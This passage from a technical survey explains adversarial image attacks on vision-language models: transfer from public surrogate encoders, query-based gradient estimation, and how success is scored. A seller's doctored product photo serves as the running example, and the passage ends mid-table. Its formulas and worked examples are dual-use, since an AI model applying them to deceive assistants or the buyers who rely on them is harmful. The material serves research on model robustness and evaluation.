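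The baseline also depends on the encoder. For LLaVA's answers to unaltered photos, one version of CLIP gave an average score of 0.281 and another gave 0.437, so researchers who use different versions can't share a cut-off.

Two unrelated captions can score above zero on metrics that count shared words, because both may contain "a", "on" and "with". Zhang, Ye and colleagues compared InstructBLIP's captions for altered photos with captions of the target. For one attack by Zhao and colleagues, the captions scored 38.9 on BLEU-1, which counts matching single words, but only 3.4 on CIDEr, which favours rare phrases. The BLEU-1 score is therefore weak evidence that the model described the target.

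Xie and colleagues object that readers can't tell from a rise in similarity from 40% to 45% whether the attack succeeded, because the answer may have moved away from the original without moving towards the target. They give a language model such as GPT-4 a description of the original photo, the target text and the victim model's answer, and ask it to score the answer. The score is 0 if the answer is similar to the original, 0.5 if it is unrelated to both the original and the target, and 1 if its main objects match the target.

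In one example, the original photo showed a rooster in a field and the target was a horse-drawn trolley full of people. The victim model described "a small bus traveling down a street", and the judge gave it 0.5. In another, the target was a few guys playing beach volleyball, and a caption about a group of men playing volleyball on the beach got 1. The judge's instructions appear to contain a mistake: the rule for a score of 1 compares the generated text with itself instead of the target. The published explanations show that the judge compared it with the target anyway, at least in those cases.

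For the canvas bag, suppose the target is "a leather handbag in a shop window". The assistant describes the unaltered photo as "a canvas bag on a wooden chair" and the altered one as "a brown leather purse on a wooden chair". The table shows how the second description scores under each rule. The similarity scores and the grade in the last row are invented.

| Rule | Score for "a brown leather purse on a wooden chair" |
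|---|---|
| Exact match | Miss |
| Keywords "leather" and "handbag" | Miss if both must appear, hit if one is enough |
| CLIP text similarity | 0.70, up from 0.50 without the attack; a hit only if the cut-off is 0.70 or lower |
| Judge with marks of 0, 0.5 and 1 | 1 if the judge goes by the bag, 0 if it goes by the chair |
| Judge that grades similarity to the target from 0 to 1, with a cut-off of 0.5 | 0.60, a hit |

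The seller would be happy with this answer because a buyer now believes the bag is leather, but an exact-match test would record a failure. The judge with three marks has no clear category for an answer that resembles both the original and the target. Such answers are common when an attack only partly replaces what the model sees.

A score of 0.5 means different things in the last two rows. For a judge that grades similarity, it can be the pass mark. In Xie and colleagues' scheme, it means the attack fooled the model but missed the target.

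### Reaching the target or only fooling the model

The half marks matter for Xie and colleagues' results. They altered ImageNet photos with a budget of 8/255, using CLIP as the surrogate model and random MS-COCO captions as targets. They tested the photos on two small captioning models (ViECap and SmallCap), on UniDiffuser and on two sizes of LLaVA-1.5. They report a "Target" rate and a "Fool" rate. The Fool rate includes every answer that no longer resembles the original, whether or not it matches the target.

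Their formula for the success rate averages the judge's marks. If the Target rate follows this formula, it includes half a point for each answer that missed the target. Let $h$ be the share of answers that match the target and $m$ the share that are merely wrong. Then

$$\text{Target} = h + \tfrac{1}{2}m, \qquad \text{Fool} = h + m, \qquad \text{so}\quad h = 2\cdot\text{Target} - \text{Fool}$$

The last column below applies this calculation, which is not in the paper.

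| Victim model | Target | Fool | Implied share that matches the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViECap | 98.4% | 99.5% | 97.3% |
| UniDiffuser | 94.2% | 98.9% | 89.5% |
| SmallCap | 56.8% | 66.5% | 47.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion weights | 14.5% | 28.4% | 0.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13 billion weights | 12.3% | 24.3% | 0.3% |

The correction changes little for the smaller models, but for LLaVA it reduces a modest success to almost none. Xie and colleagues don't explain how they computed the Target column, but the numbers fit this reading well. They tested five attacks on each size of LLaVA, and in all ten cases the Target rate was between 51% and 60% of the Fool rate. This is what we would expect if nearly all the fooled answers missed the target and received half marks.

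Xie and colleagues conclude that it is much easier to make large VLMs give unrelated answers than targeted ones. According to the corrected figures, their attack fooled the smaller LLaVA in more than a quarter of cases but steered it to the target in fewer than one in a hundred. This gave anyone designing a transfer attack at the time a good reason to settle for untargeted errors.

The choice of rule can change which attack looks better. On ViECap, one of the two older attacks by Zhao and colleagues had a higher average text similarity than the other (77.0% against 75.4%) but a lower Target rate (69.3% against 76.6%). Average similarity can rise because many answers move slightly closer to their targets, but a judge gives an answer full marks only if its main objects match the target's.

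### Targeted work since 2025

More recent work includes targeted attacks. TokRA and Attention Hijacking, both from 2026, are targeted white-box or gray-box attacks. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) tests both targeted and untargeted attacks, and in one example makes a VLM mistake a military tank for an ambulance.

Targeted transfer has also improved. *SGHA-Attack* (2026) reports separate rates for fooling a model and for reaching the target. The full method fooled LLaVA in 99.6% of cases and reached the target in 96.4%. With only one of its four loss terms, those rates were 67.7% and 27.6%. Because 27.6% is less than half of 67.7%, the target rates can't include half credit for every answer that was wrong but missed the target. They are therefore not directly comparable with the Target rates of Xie and colleagues, though the two papers use similar column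 names.

Success still varies widely between methods and victim models. *DarkLLM* (2026), which trains a language model to produce attacks, tests both untargeted and targeted attacks on commercial models. In its comparison, targeted attacks by one method that computes a separate change for each image succeeded in at most 3% of cases on six models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash.

No survey has yet counted the attacks of 2025 and 2026 by goal, so it's unclear whether most are now targeted. Untargeted work continues, though. QAVA, from 2025, is designed only to make answers wrong. *Grounding-Driven Attack* leaves a targeted version to future work, and suggests it would have to suppress the evidence for the original content while also moving the image towards a description of the target.

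## Targeted black-box attacks by transfer from public models

A seller who doesn't have the assistant's weights can compute gradients on other models. In a transfer attack, the seller downloads one or more public models as surrogates and alters the photo until they misidentify the canvas bag as leather. The seller then uploads the photo and hopes that the assistant makes the same mistake. The seller doesn't use the assistant's replies to compute the changes.

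### Why an error transfers more readily than a chosen answer

The seller's pattern can work even though it is tuned to weights that the assistant doesn't have, and the weighted sum from the first section shows why. There, a pattern computed from the weights shifted the score by 106, and random noise shifted it by about 0.2. Suppose a second model also computes a weighted sum, and its weights have the same signs as the first model's for 52% of the pixel values, where chance would give 50%. The pattern then pushes the second score the right way at 52% of the values and the wrong way at 48%, so the score shifts by 4% of 106, or about 4.2, which is more than 20 times the effect of random noise.

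This loss is more likely to make a targeted attack fail. In Carlini and Wagner's ImageNet tests, reaching an average target took about three times as large a change as causing an arbitrary error. If the second model makes some error once its score has shifted by 3 but needs a shift of 9 to answer "leather", the transferred 4.2 is enough only for the error. The altered photo may also stop both models from answering "canvas" but lead them to different wrong answers. If the surrogate answers "leather" and the assistant answers "paper", only the untargeted attack has transferred.

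Liu, Chen and colleagues (2017) measured the difference on ImageNet classifiers in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*. Untargeted examples that transferred were easy to find, but targeted examples computed with the methods of the time almost never took their target label with them. The researchers got many more to transfer by attacking several surrogates $f_1, \dots, f_M$ at once:

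$$\min_{\delta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i\, L\big(f_i(x+\delta),\, t\big)$$

The weights $w_i$ set how much each surrogate counts. A pattern that must produce the target on every surrogate can rely less on the quirks of any one. Nearly all later transfer attacks on VLMs use such an ensemble.

Zhao, Liu and Larson (2021), in *On Success and Simplicity*, found that targeted attacks had transferred poorly partly because earlier researchers stopped them after too few steps. An attack can fool the surrogate long before it is strong enough to transfer, so success on the surrogate is a poor signal for when to stop. The usual loss also made extra steps less effective, because its gradient shrinks towards zero once the surrogate is nearly certain of the target. Zhao, Liu and Larson instead maximised the target's raw score, which can keep rising, and simple attacks then transferred surprisingly well.

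### Matching a text or a picture of it

VLMs that answer in free text have no list of labels to aim at, so in 2023 Zhao and colleagues aimed at embeddings. Their attacker chooses a target text $t$, such as "a leather handbag in a shop window", and holds a public image encoder $I$ and the matching text encoder $E$. One version of the attack moves the photo's embedding towards that of the text:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ I(x+\delta)^{\top} E(t)$$

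The other first has a public image generator $h$ draw a picture of the text, then moves the photo's embedding towards that of the picture:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ I(x+\delta)^{\top} I(h(t))$$

The attacker needs no gradients from the generator and could use a commercial one. Both versions took 100 PGD steps and less than a second per photo.

On the surrogate itself, altering photos to match the target text works far better than altering them to match a generated picture of that text. With one version of CLIP, the average similarity to the target text was 0.142 for unaltered photos, 0.302 for photos altered to match the picture, and 0.570 for photos altered to match the text. The generated pictures themselves scored 0.313. On other models, matching the picture worked better. The table gives the similarity between each victim model's answer and the target text at a budget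 of 8/255.

| Victim model | No attack | Photo matched to the text | Photo matched to the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.450 | 0.483 | 0.755 |
| UniDiffuser | 0.402 | 0.656 | 0.700 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.452 | 0.483 | 0.543 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.417 | 0.443 | 0.522 |
| Img2Prompt | 0.461 | 0.470 | 0.476 |
| LLaVA | 0.388 | 0.397 | 0.400 |

The text-matching scores for BLIP and BLIP-2 are identical to three decimals under all five text encoders used for scoring, so one row may be a copying error. Even with both models excluded, matching the picture did better than matching the text on every remaining victim.

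Zhao and colleagues suspect that matching the text overfits the surrogate, and the CLIP scores support this. The altered photo scores 0.570 against the text, much higher than a real picture of the same scene, so its embedding must lie where pictures normally don't. Other models won't necessarily respond to such an image as the surrogate does. A picture of a leather handbag is a more modest target, but any competent model would recognise it.

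The results also vary with the victim. BLIP was both a surrogate and a victim, so its rise from 0.450 to 0.755 may not reflect transfer alone. LLaVA's answers barely changed, although its encoder comes from the CLIP family. Sharing a family also helped little when Zhang, Ye and colleagues used the picture-matching attack on a small version of CLIP and tested the photos on a larger one. The larger model ranked the target's caption first for only 0.2% of them.

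### From one embedding to many views

Zhang, Ye and colleagues developed AnyAttack, which trains a neural network to produce the perturbation. The network $F$ receives the embedding of a picture $x$ and returns a pattern of noise. During training, the researchers add that noise to an unrelated photo $x_r$ and adjust $F$ until the encoder takes the sum for the original picture:

$$\min_{F}\ L\big(I(x_r + F(I(x))),\ I(x)\big)$$

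Each picture serves as its own target, so training needed no labels and could use LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned images. To attack the assistant, the seller would feed a photo of a leather handbag to the trained network and add the resulting noise to the photo of the canvas bag. The noise depends only on the target, so the seller could add the same noise to all 500 product photos.

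AnyAttack made the larger version of CLIP rank the target's caption first for 12.0% of photos. The rate was 4.8% without the additional surrogate models that Zhang, Ye and colleagues used to refine the attack's network.

M-Attack, which Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) presented in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, computes a separate pattern for each photo again. At every step it cuts a random section out of the photo and another out of the target picture, enlarges both and makes their embeddings more similar, averaged over several surrogates $I_j$:

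$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \cos\Big(I_j\big(\mathrm{crop}(x+\delta)\big),\ I_j\big(\mathrm{crop}'(x_t)\big)\Big)$$

If the target is a leather handbag, one section may show the clasp and the next a strap. The pattern therefore has to suggest details of the target in many places and at many sizes, and can't depend on a single coincidence in how a surrogate encodes the whole image.

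The same group later found that this procedure is inefficient. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the gradients from two sections of the same photo. Even when the sections shared more than half their area, the gradients were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.1. The researchers attribute this to the encoders dividing an image into squares at fixed positions. Shifting a section a few pixels to the right changes the pixels in every square, and the gradient changes almost completely. Cropping the target adds to the problem because it changes the attack's goal at each step.

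Their revised attack, M-Attack-V2, averages the gradient over $K$ sections before each step. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the gradient from one section and $\bar\rho$ the average correlation between the sections' deviations from the mean, the variance of the average is at most

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\bar\rho\,\sigma^2$$

With ten sections and a correlation of 0.1, the bound is 19% of the original variance. Using a hundred sections lowers it only to about 11%, so most of the reduction comes from the first ten. M-Attack-V2 also crops the target only slightly and adds two similar pictures from a public collection as extra targets. If the target is a leather handbag, these might be photos of other leather handbags.

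Other groups have changed what the attack matches. FOA-Attack also matches the features of individual image regions. VCP-Attack (2026) uses a contrastive method to align the photo with the target in parts of the embedding space that it constructs during the attack.

### O-Attack

In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (September 2026) questioned an assumption that nearly all these methods share. An encoder processes an image in a sequence of layers, and most attackers match only the last layer's output, because developers train CLIP to align images with captions there. They compared how different layers arrange the same 1,000 photos and captions. Several late layers of the image encoder matched late layers of the text encoder at least as well as the two encoders' last layers matched each other. The encoders of two VLMs also resembled the CLIP surrogates most closely at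 layers before the last.

O-Attack therefore matches a block of late layers, and uses two further techniques to keep the pattern from fitting the surrogates too closely. At each step it randomly switches off some of the surrogates' internal connections, a technique called dropout, so that three surrogates behave like many slightly different ones. It also rewards agreement among them. In simplified form, it solves

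$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ \mu(\delta) - \lambda\,\sigma^2(\delta)$$

where $\mu$ is the average similarity to the target over all surrogates and cropped views, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of those similarities. Suppose one pattern scores 0.9 on one surrogate and 0.1 on another, while a second pattern scores 0.5 on both. The averages are equal, but the attack prefers the second pattern, because the first probably exploits a quirk of one surrogate. Nie and colleagues prove that this objective limits how badly the pattern can do on a new model, but only if the new model behaves roughly like some mixture of the surrogates. They stress that this guarantees nothing for an arbitrary victim.

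The similarity measure also rises when the photo moves towards a caption of the target and away from a caption of the original. Matching text alone did poorly in 2023, but here it helps as a supplement to the target picture. O-Attack's success rate averaged 81.4% across six victim models. It fell to 64.2% without the captions and to 71.2% without dropout.

The perturbations have changed since 2023. Zhao and colleagues amplified theirs tenfold and gave them to a captioning model, which described nothing related to the target. Nie and colleagues show amplified O-Attack perturbations with visible outlines of the target. They present only three pairs of images, but if these are typical, the attack in effect draws a faint version of the target over the photo. That would help explain why such different models respond to it.

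### Results on commercial models

The subtitle of M-Attack's paper claims a success rate of over 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. Nie and colleagues measured an average of 36.2% for the same attack on ten newer models. The following table shows why context matters when reading such figures. In every row with a percentage, an AI judge compared the victim model's description of the altered photo with its description of the target picture and gave a score from 0 to 1.

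| Attack | Tested by | Victim model | Budget | Success rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture matching (2023) | Zhao and colleagues | LLaVA | 8/255 | None; average text similarity | 0.400 (0.388 without attack) |
| AnyAttack | Zhao, Li and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra | 16/255 | Judge, cut-off 0.3 | 28% |
| AnyAttack | Nie and colleagues | Ten models, average | 16/255 | Judge, above 0.5 | 2.1% |
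| M-Attack | Zhao, Li and colleagues | GPT-5, low reasoning effort | 16/255 | Judge, cut-off 0.3 | 98% |
| M-Attack | Zhao, Li and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra | 16/255 | Judge, cut-off 0.3 | 40% |
| M-Attack | Zhao, Li and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 16/255 | Judge, cut-off 0.3 | 85% |
| M-Attack | Zhao, Li and colleagues | Grok 4.7 | 16/255 | Judge, cut-off 0.3 | 95% |
| M-Attack | Nie and colleagues | Ten models, average | 16/255 | Judge, above 0.5 | 36.2% |
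| M-Attack-V2 | Zhao, Li and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra | 8/255 | Judge, cut-off 0.3 | 44% |
| M-Attack-V2 | Zhao, Li and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra | 16/255 | Judge, cut-off 0.3 | 60% |
| M-Attack-V2 | Nie and colleagues | Ten models, average | 16/255 | Judge, above 0.5 | 65.5% |
| O-Attack | Nie and colleagues | Six of the ten, average | 8/255 | Judge, above 0.5 | 47.7% |
| O-Attack | Nie and colleagues | Six of the ten, average | 16/255 | Judge, above 0.5 | 81.4% |
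| O-Attack | Nie and colleagues | Ten models, average | 16/255 | Judge, above 0.5 | 77.1% |

Part of the gap between 90% and 36.2% comes from testing newer victim models. M-Attack's success rate fell from 98% on GPT-5 to 40% on GPT-6 Astra, with the cut-off unchanged at 0.3. Zhao, Li and colleagues also changed the judge, from GPT-4o for the older models to GPT-6.1 Sol for the newer ones. But a stricter judge is unlikely to be the main cause of the drop, because GPT-6.1 Sol still passed 95% of the attacks on Grok 4.7.

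Nie and colleagues measured success rates for M-Attack of only 42.8% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 37.6% on Grok 4.3. Both are older than the models on which Zhao, Li and colleagues measured 85% and 95%, so newer victims can't explain the rest of the gap. The different cut-offs for success are the likelier reason. Nie and colleagues told their judge that a score between 0.3 and 0.5 means two descriptions are "related but not highly similar". If the target shows a man asleep among cats, "a cat on a sofa" might score 0.4, which is a success under one cut-off and a failure under the other. M-Attack's average scores, 0.452 on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.469 on Grok 4.3, also fall between the two cut-offs. The target pictures differed too, and Nie and colleagues varied the cut-off only for O-Attack and FOA-Attack, so it is unknown how much each cause contributed.

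Small samples make the results noisy, so differences of ten points between two papers mean little. Zhao, Li and colleagues used 100 pairs of photos in their main tests. When they used 1,000 pairs instead, M-Attack fell from 40% to 28% on GPT-6 Astra and M-Attack-V2 from 60% to 53%. On GPT-6 Luna, M-Attack-V2 scored 76% in one table and 58% in another with nominally the same settings.

The ranking of the attacks is more reliable than the percentages. Nie and colleagues had an interest in showing that M-Attack-V2 falls short, but they too found it much stronger than M-Attack. No rival group has run such a test on O-Attack. In its developers' own comparison, O-Attack beat M-Attack-V2 on all ten models, by anywhere from 1.7 points on GLM-4.6V to 30.7 on GPT-5.4.

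Attacks can also perform far worse when other researchers test them. In its original paper, SGHA-Attack reached its target on LLaVA in 96.4% of cases, but Zhao, Li and colleagues measured a success rate of at most 4% on six commercial models. They had to replace some unreleased reference images with the official fallback, which may have weakened the attack.

Nie and colleagues call their ten victim models "frontier commercial", but elsewhere in the paper they describe four of them as open-weight, and their list of model identifiers shows that "Gemini 3.1" was the lighter Flash-Lite version. They did not test GPT-6 Astra, so O-Attack's 77.1% can't be compared with M-Attack-V2's 60% on that model.

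### What the surrogates and the budget contribute

A low success rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model is robust, because the surrogates may be a poor match for it. Zhao, Li and colleagues ran tests with only two surrogates at a time. Two CLIP encoders that divide images into squares of 32 by 32 pixels gave a success rate of 70% on Claude 3.7, while two that use 14-pixel squares gave 6%. On GPT-4o, the first pair gave 79% and the second gave 94%. Testing with only the second pair would have made Claude 3.7 look nearly immune.

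With four surrogates, M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 99% of photos against GPT-4o and 67% against Claude 3.7. The order reversed for the companies' newer models, with success on 60% of photos against GPT-6 Astra and 97% against Claude Sonnet 5.5. The companies haven't said what changed in their encoders, so any explanation is a guess. Adding two surrogates from outside the CLIP family raised the rate on GPT-6 Astra from 60% to 73%, which suggests that some of its apparent resistance comes from a poor match between the surrogates and its encoder.

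Transfer also takes a larger perturbation budget than an attack that uses the model's weights. When Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar attacked Qwen3-VL through its own encoder and connector, the model confirmed the target in 80.6% of cases with a budget of 4/255. O-Attack's success rate on the same model was 88.3% with a budget of 16/255. The two results use different success criteria, so the fourfold difference in budget is only a rough guide.

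Halving the budget from 16/255 to 8/255 lowered O-Attack's success rate by 25 percentage points on GPT-5.4 and 55 on Kimi K2.5. The results at the smaller budget are all whole percentages, which suggests that Nie and colleagues used about 100 photos there instead of 1,000. At 4/255, no attack that Zhao, Li and colleagues tested succeeded more than 20% of the time on the GPT-6 models, though M-Attack-V2 still succeeded 57% of the time on Grok 4.7.

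### What counts as reaching the target

The targets in these tests are whole scenes. In one of O-Attack's examples, the original photo shows a butterfly and the target shows a person in bed with cats. The answers that Nie and colleagues print describe a person in bed, nearly always with cats. These answers differ in the number of cats and the colour of the blanket, but the judge is instructed to ignore such details.

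Some answers combine the original and target images. For a photo of a motorboat with sheep as the target, Claude Sonnet 4.6 described three sheep looking out of a red truck with a Yamaha boat on top. For a toy fire engine with geese as the target, several models put the geese beside a colourful dock. Gemini 3.1 called that image surreal and composite. The judge's instructions allow a high score when one description contains extra information that doesn't contradict the other, so mixed scenes can count as successes. TokRA's stricter test also required the model to deny that the original object was present, so it would reject many of these answers.

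The model's answer often matches the target only approximately. On Claude Sonnet 5.5, the judge passed 97% of M-Attack-V2's photos, but the answer contained all of the target's keywords in only 48% of cases. On GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 60% and 20%.

Nie and colleagues also asked six models questions about altered photos. Average accuracy fell from 60.7% to 16.1%, so the attack isn't limited to requests for a description. But the questions were about the original photos and any wrong answer lowered the score, so this is an untargeted measure. It doesn't show whether the models answered as if they had received the target picture.

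### Changing the scene and changing the behaviour

Scene attacks succeeded, but *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2025) reports a negative result from tests on more than 40 open models. The researchers used gradients to compute images that make a VLM comply with harmful requests. The images worked on the models used to compute them but had little or no effect on others. Attacking several models at once didn't generally help, and neither did a shared vision encoder or language model. Transfer partly succeeded only between near-copies, such as two stages in the training of one model, and improved with larger ensembles of very similar models.

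Attacks that force exact words have also transferred poorly. Bailey and colleagues computed images to make a model output a fixed sentence, and Luo and colleagues did the same for the word "unknown", but models that weren't used to compute the images seldom or never produced those outputs.

One explanation is that models are more alike in what they recognise in a photo than in how they respond to it. Any useful VLM has to represent a leather handbag so that it can produce the word "handbag", and developers train for this on similar images and captions. Nothing in training gives two models a common representation of "comply with every request". An attacker who optimises an image through the whole model to cause that compliance may find vectors that happen to work on one language model but have no effect on another.

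The evidence fits this explanation but doesn't establish it, because the attacks differ in method as well as goal. Schaeffer and colleagues computed their jailbreak images through complete VLMs, while the scene attacks use image encoders, random crops and a target picture. The jailbreaks may have failed to transfer because of the method. Someone could test this by computing a scene attack through complete VLMs with Schaeffer and colleagues' procedure. If the scene attack transferred and the jailbreak still didn't, the goal would be the likelier cause.

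The distinction also fails to hold when a model's behaviour depends on what it recognises. Jailbreak in Pieces makes an image resemble a dangerous object to the model, and O-Attack has made models classify unsafe photos as safe. In both cases, the attacker changes what the image appears to show, and the model responds as it normally would to that content.

The seller is in a similar position, since an assistant that mistakes the bag for leather will call it leather without further manipulation. But the seller wants the assistant to get only the material wrong, whereas the scene attacks change the whole scene, for example from a butterfly to a bedroom. Their scoring rules also don't count details such as whether a bag is leather or canvas.

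## Targeted black-box attacks by querying the model

A seller who relies on transfer learns whether the photo works only after uploading it. If the assistant answers questions about test uploads, the seller can run a query attack, using the replies to improve the photo step by step. The seller still can't compute the gradient that PGD needs, but they can estimate it.

### Estimating a gradient from random nudges

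The seller adds faint random noise to the photo, uploads the result and checks whether the answer has moved closer to "leather". After trying many noise patterns, the seller averages them, giving a positive weight to those that helped and a negative weight to those that hurt. Changes that made no difference tend to cancel out in the average.

In 2023, Zhao and colleagues applied this idea to VLMs with what they call the random gradient-free method. Let $s(x)$ be the similarity between the embedding of the model's answer to photo $x$ and the embedding of the target text. The estimate is

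$$\nabla_x s(x) \approx \frac{1}{N\sigma}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big[s(x+\sigma\delta_n)-s(x)\big]\,\delta_n$$

Here $N$ is the number of nudges and $\sigma$ sets their size. Each $\delta_n$ is a random pattern of numbers, one per pixel value, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1.

Suppose a photo had only two pixel values and its answer had a similarity of 0.40 to the target. The seller tries four nudges with $\sigma = 2$:

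| Change to the two pixel values | New similarity | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| +2, +2 | 0.38 | −0.02 |
| +2, −2 | 0.46 | +0.06 |
| −2, +2 | 0.34 | −0.06 |
| −2, −2 | 0.42 | +0.02 |

For the first pixel value, the seller adds the differences, reversing the sign wherever the nudge lowered that value: −0.02 + 0.06 + 0.06 − 0.02 = 0.08. Dividing by $N\sigma = 8$ gives 0.01. The same calculation for the second value gives −0.02, so the seller should raise the first value and lower the second. With only the first and last nudges, both estimates would have been −0.01, and the seller would have moved the first value the wrong way.

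A real photo has 338,688 pixel values, and 100 nudges are too few to separate their effects. In the weighted sum from the first section, an estimate from 100 nudges would have the right sign for only about 50.7% of the values, even if the attacker could read the score exactly. Eight PGD steps of 1/255, each with a new estimate, would shift the score by about 1.5. Random noise shifts it by 0.2, the transferred pattern in the previous section's example by 4.2, and a pattern computed from the weights by 106. In this example, querying alone works much less well than transfer, but it is useful for improving a transferred photo.

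### Reading probabilities or only the answer

Researchers call a query attack score-based if the attacker sees the model's probabilities, and decision-based or hard-label if the attacker sees only the final answer. A score-based attacker can see the probability of "leather" rise from 2.0% to 2.1% with just one query.

To notice the same rise, an attacker who sees only sampled text has to compare how often "leather" appears for each photo. They would need about 40,000 answers per photo just for the expected difference to be as large as its typical random error. If the model always picks the most probable token, there is no random error, but most nudges leave the answer as "canvas" and so add nothing to the estimate.

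Some attacks described as black-box need the model's output probabilities. Guan, Jin and Wang (2026), in *Crafting Adversarial Inputs for Large Vision-Language Models Using Black-Box Optimization*, estimate gradients to jailbreak three open VLMs. They say their attacker needs only inputs and outputs, but their loss depends on the probability of chosen harmful sentences, which a chat window doesn't show. Their nudges to the image also have a scale of 0.0001, while neighbouring values in an ordinary image file are 1/255 (about 0.004) apart, so saving the photo would usually erase them.

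The attack could use up to 50,000 forward passes per model. Its best success rate was 83.0%, on InstructBLIP, with no limit on how much the image could change. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the many passes and noisy gradients make the attack slow.

A decision-based attacker can avoid small nudges. The seller could start from a photo of a leather handbag, for which the assistant already answers "leather", and blend in more and more of the canvas bag as long as the answer stays "leather". In *B-AVIBench*, Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2024) adapted three decision-based attacks to 14 open VLMs, with at most 1,500 queries per image. Their version is untargeted and adds noise until the answer scores zero on the benchmark's own measure, then looks for a smaller change that keeps the score at zero.

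Untargeted attacks can take very few queries when the model returns labels. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, a 2026 paper, reports attacks on four commercial image-labelling services, including Google Cloud Vision, with 10 to 20 queries each. The paper's ImageNet results are untargeted, so they don't show that the method could force a chosen answer in free text.

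Free text gives a targeted attacker more guidance than a single label. If the model's answer changes from "a canvas bag" to "a brown bag", it becomes more similar to the target, "a brown leather bag", even though "leather" hasn't appeared yet.

### What queries added to transfer in 2023

Zhao and colleagues used this graded signal. They first used public encoders to alter photos to match a picture of the target, then took eight PGD steps from those photos, with 100 nudges per step. The table shows the average similarity between the models' answers and the target text.

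| Victim model | After transfer | After queries | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.755 | 0.846 | 0.091 |
| UniDiffuser | 0.700 | 0.743 | 0.043 |
| Img2Prompt | 0.476 | 0.791 | 0.315 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.543 | 0.638 | 0.095 |
| LLaVA | 0.400 | 0.542 | 0.142 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.522 | 0.614 | 0.092 |

Queries helped most on LLaVA and Img2Prompt, where transfer had helped least. On UniDiffuser, with a fixed total perturbation budget, a combination of transfer and queries did better than either alone.

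LLaVA's answers already scored 0.388 without any attack, so its score of 0.542 after the attack may reflect only a partial resemblance to the target. The query stage also optimises the same kind of similarity that is reported as the result, which could favour answers that score well without describing the target. But the scores rose under all five text encoders used for the evaluation, so the gain doesn't depend on any one of them.

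The nudges had a standard deviation of 8/255, equal to the whole perturbation budget. Large nudges are more likely to change the text, but they can also destroy the effect the attacker is trying to improve. In a separate test, Zhao and colleagues added random noise to a finished attack image that had made UniDiffuser describe a bird on a tree branch. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.025, or about 6/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, the model described the bird on a sunflower, which came from the original picture.

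### Newer attacks and commercial models

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, tested Zhao and colleagues' query attack on GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, where it succeeded on 3%, 2% and 0% of photos respectively. Transfer alone, from the same surrogate, had succeeded on 4%, 1% and 3%, so the queries made no clear difference. In another test, with 61 to 241 queries per photo, the rate stayed between 0% and 2%. The attack's original settings use more queries, and starting the query stage from a stronger transferred photo might also have helped.

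Their own attack, VISTA, uses queries to decide where to change the photo. It covers parts of the photo, asks the victim model to describe what remains, and tests how readily the model accepts suggestions that the target is present. It then computes the perturbation on eight public encoders and concentrates it on the regions that affected the answers most. A photo of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 pixel values but only 49 squares of 32 by 32 pixels to rank, so 121 queries can reveal much more about the squares than about the individual values.

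A second version sends the same questions to an open model, Qwen3-VL, and doesn't query the victim until the final test. Comparing the two versions shows what the victim's replies contribute.

| Source of the map of sensitive regions | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 91% | 83% | 19% |
| Qwen3-VL, no queries to the victim | 93% | 81% | 64% |
| The victim, 121 queries | 97% | 85% | 70% |

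The map made a large difference on Claude, but an open model's map provided most of the benefit. Querying the victim model raised the success rate by another four to six percentage points. With 100 photo pairs for each of three models, that is 14 more successes out of 300, which could partly be chance.

The improvement on Claude may also look larger than it is because the other attacks did unusually badly in this test. M-Attack succeeded on only 9% of photos, whereas Nie and colleagues had measured 42.8% on the same model with a stricter cut-off.

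*Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (Ai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes HardPatch, a method that computes its changes to a photo without surrogates or probabilities. It divides the photo into 49 squares and blanks each in turn to see how much the answer changes, then puts noise in up to four of the most sensitive squares. At each step, it tries 200 small changes to the noise and averages those that bring the answer closer to the target, regardless of how much closer.

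With the target "Unknown", the answers had an average similarity to the target of 0.759 on GPT-4V and 0.772 on Claude 3.5, both below the 0.8 threshold that Ai and colleagues set for a targeted success. A control test on BLIP-2 suggests that models don't answer "Unknown" only because the noise hides the main object. Covering the squares without optimising the noise gave a similarity of 0.463, compared with 0.841 for the full attack.

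The reported number of queries, about 100 to 300 per attack, is harder to accept. The paper's settings call for 100 steps of 200 nudges per square, which is 20,000 queries for one square and 80,000 for four. Even one step, together with the 49 tests that rank the squares, takes more than the 150 queries in the paper's main comparison.

There is still little evidence on this kind of attack. *HQA-VLAttack*, a 2026 paper on models that match images with text, describes research on attacks in which the attacker sees only the model's predicted results as "in its infancy".

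### What the queries cost

With Zhao and colleagues' settings, the attack queries the model with 800 slightly altered copies of each image. It also queries the current photo once per step, for a total of 808 queries. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report that their 121 queries per image cost $0.154 to $0.213 on the three commercial models, or about 0.13 to 0.18 cents per query. The table applies these per-query prices to the other attacks.

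| Attack | Queries per image | Cost per image |
|---|---|---|
| VISTA, probing the victim | 121 | $0.15–0.21 |
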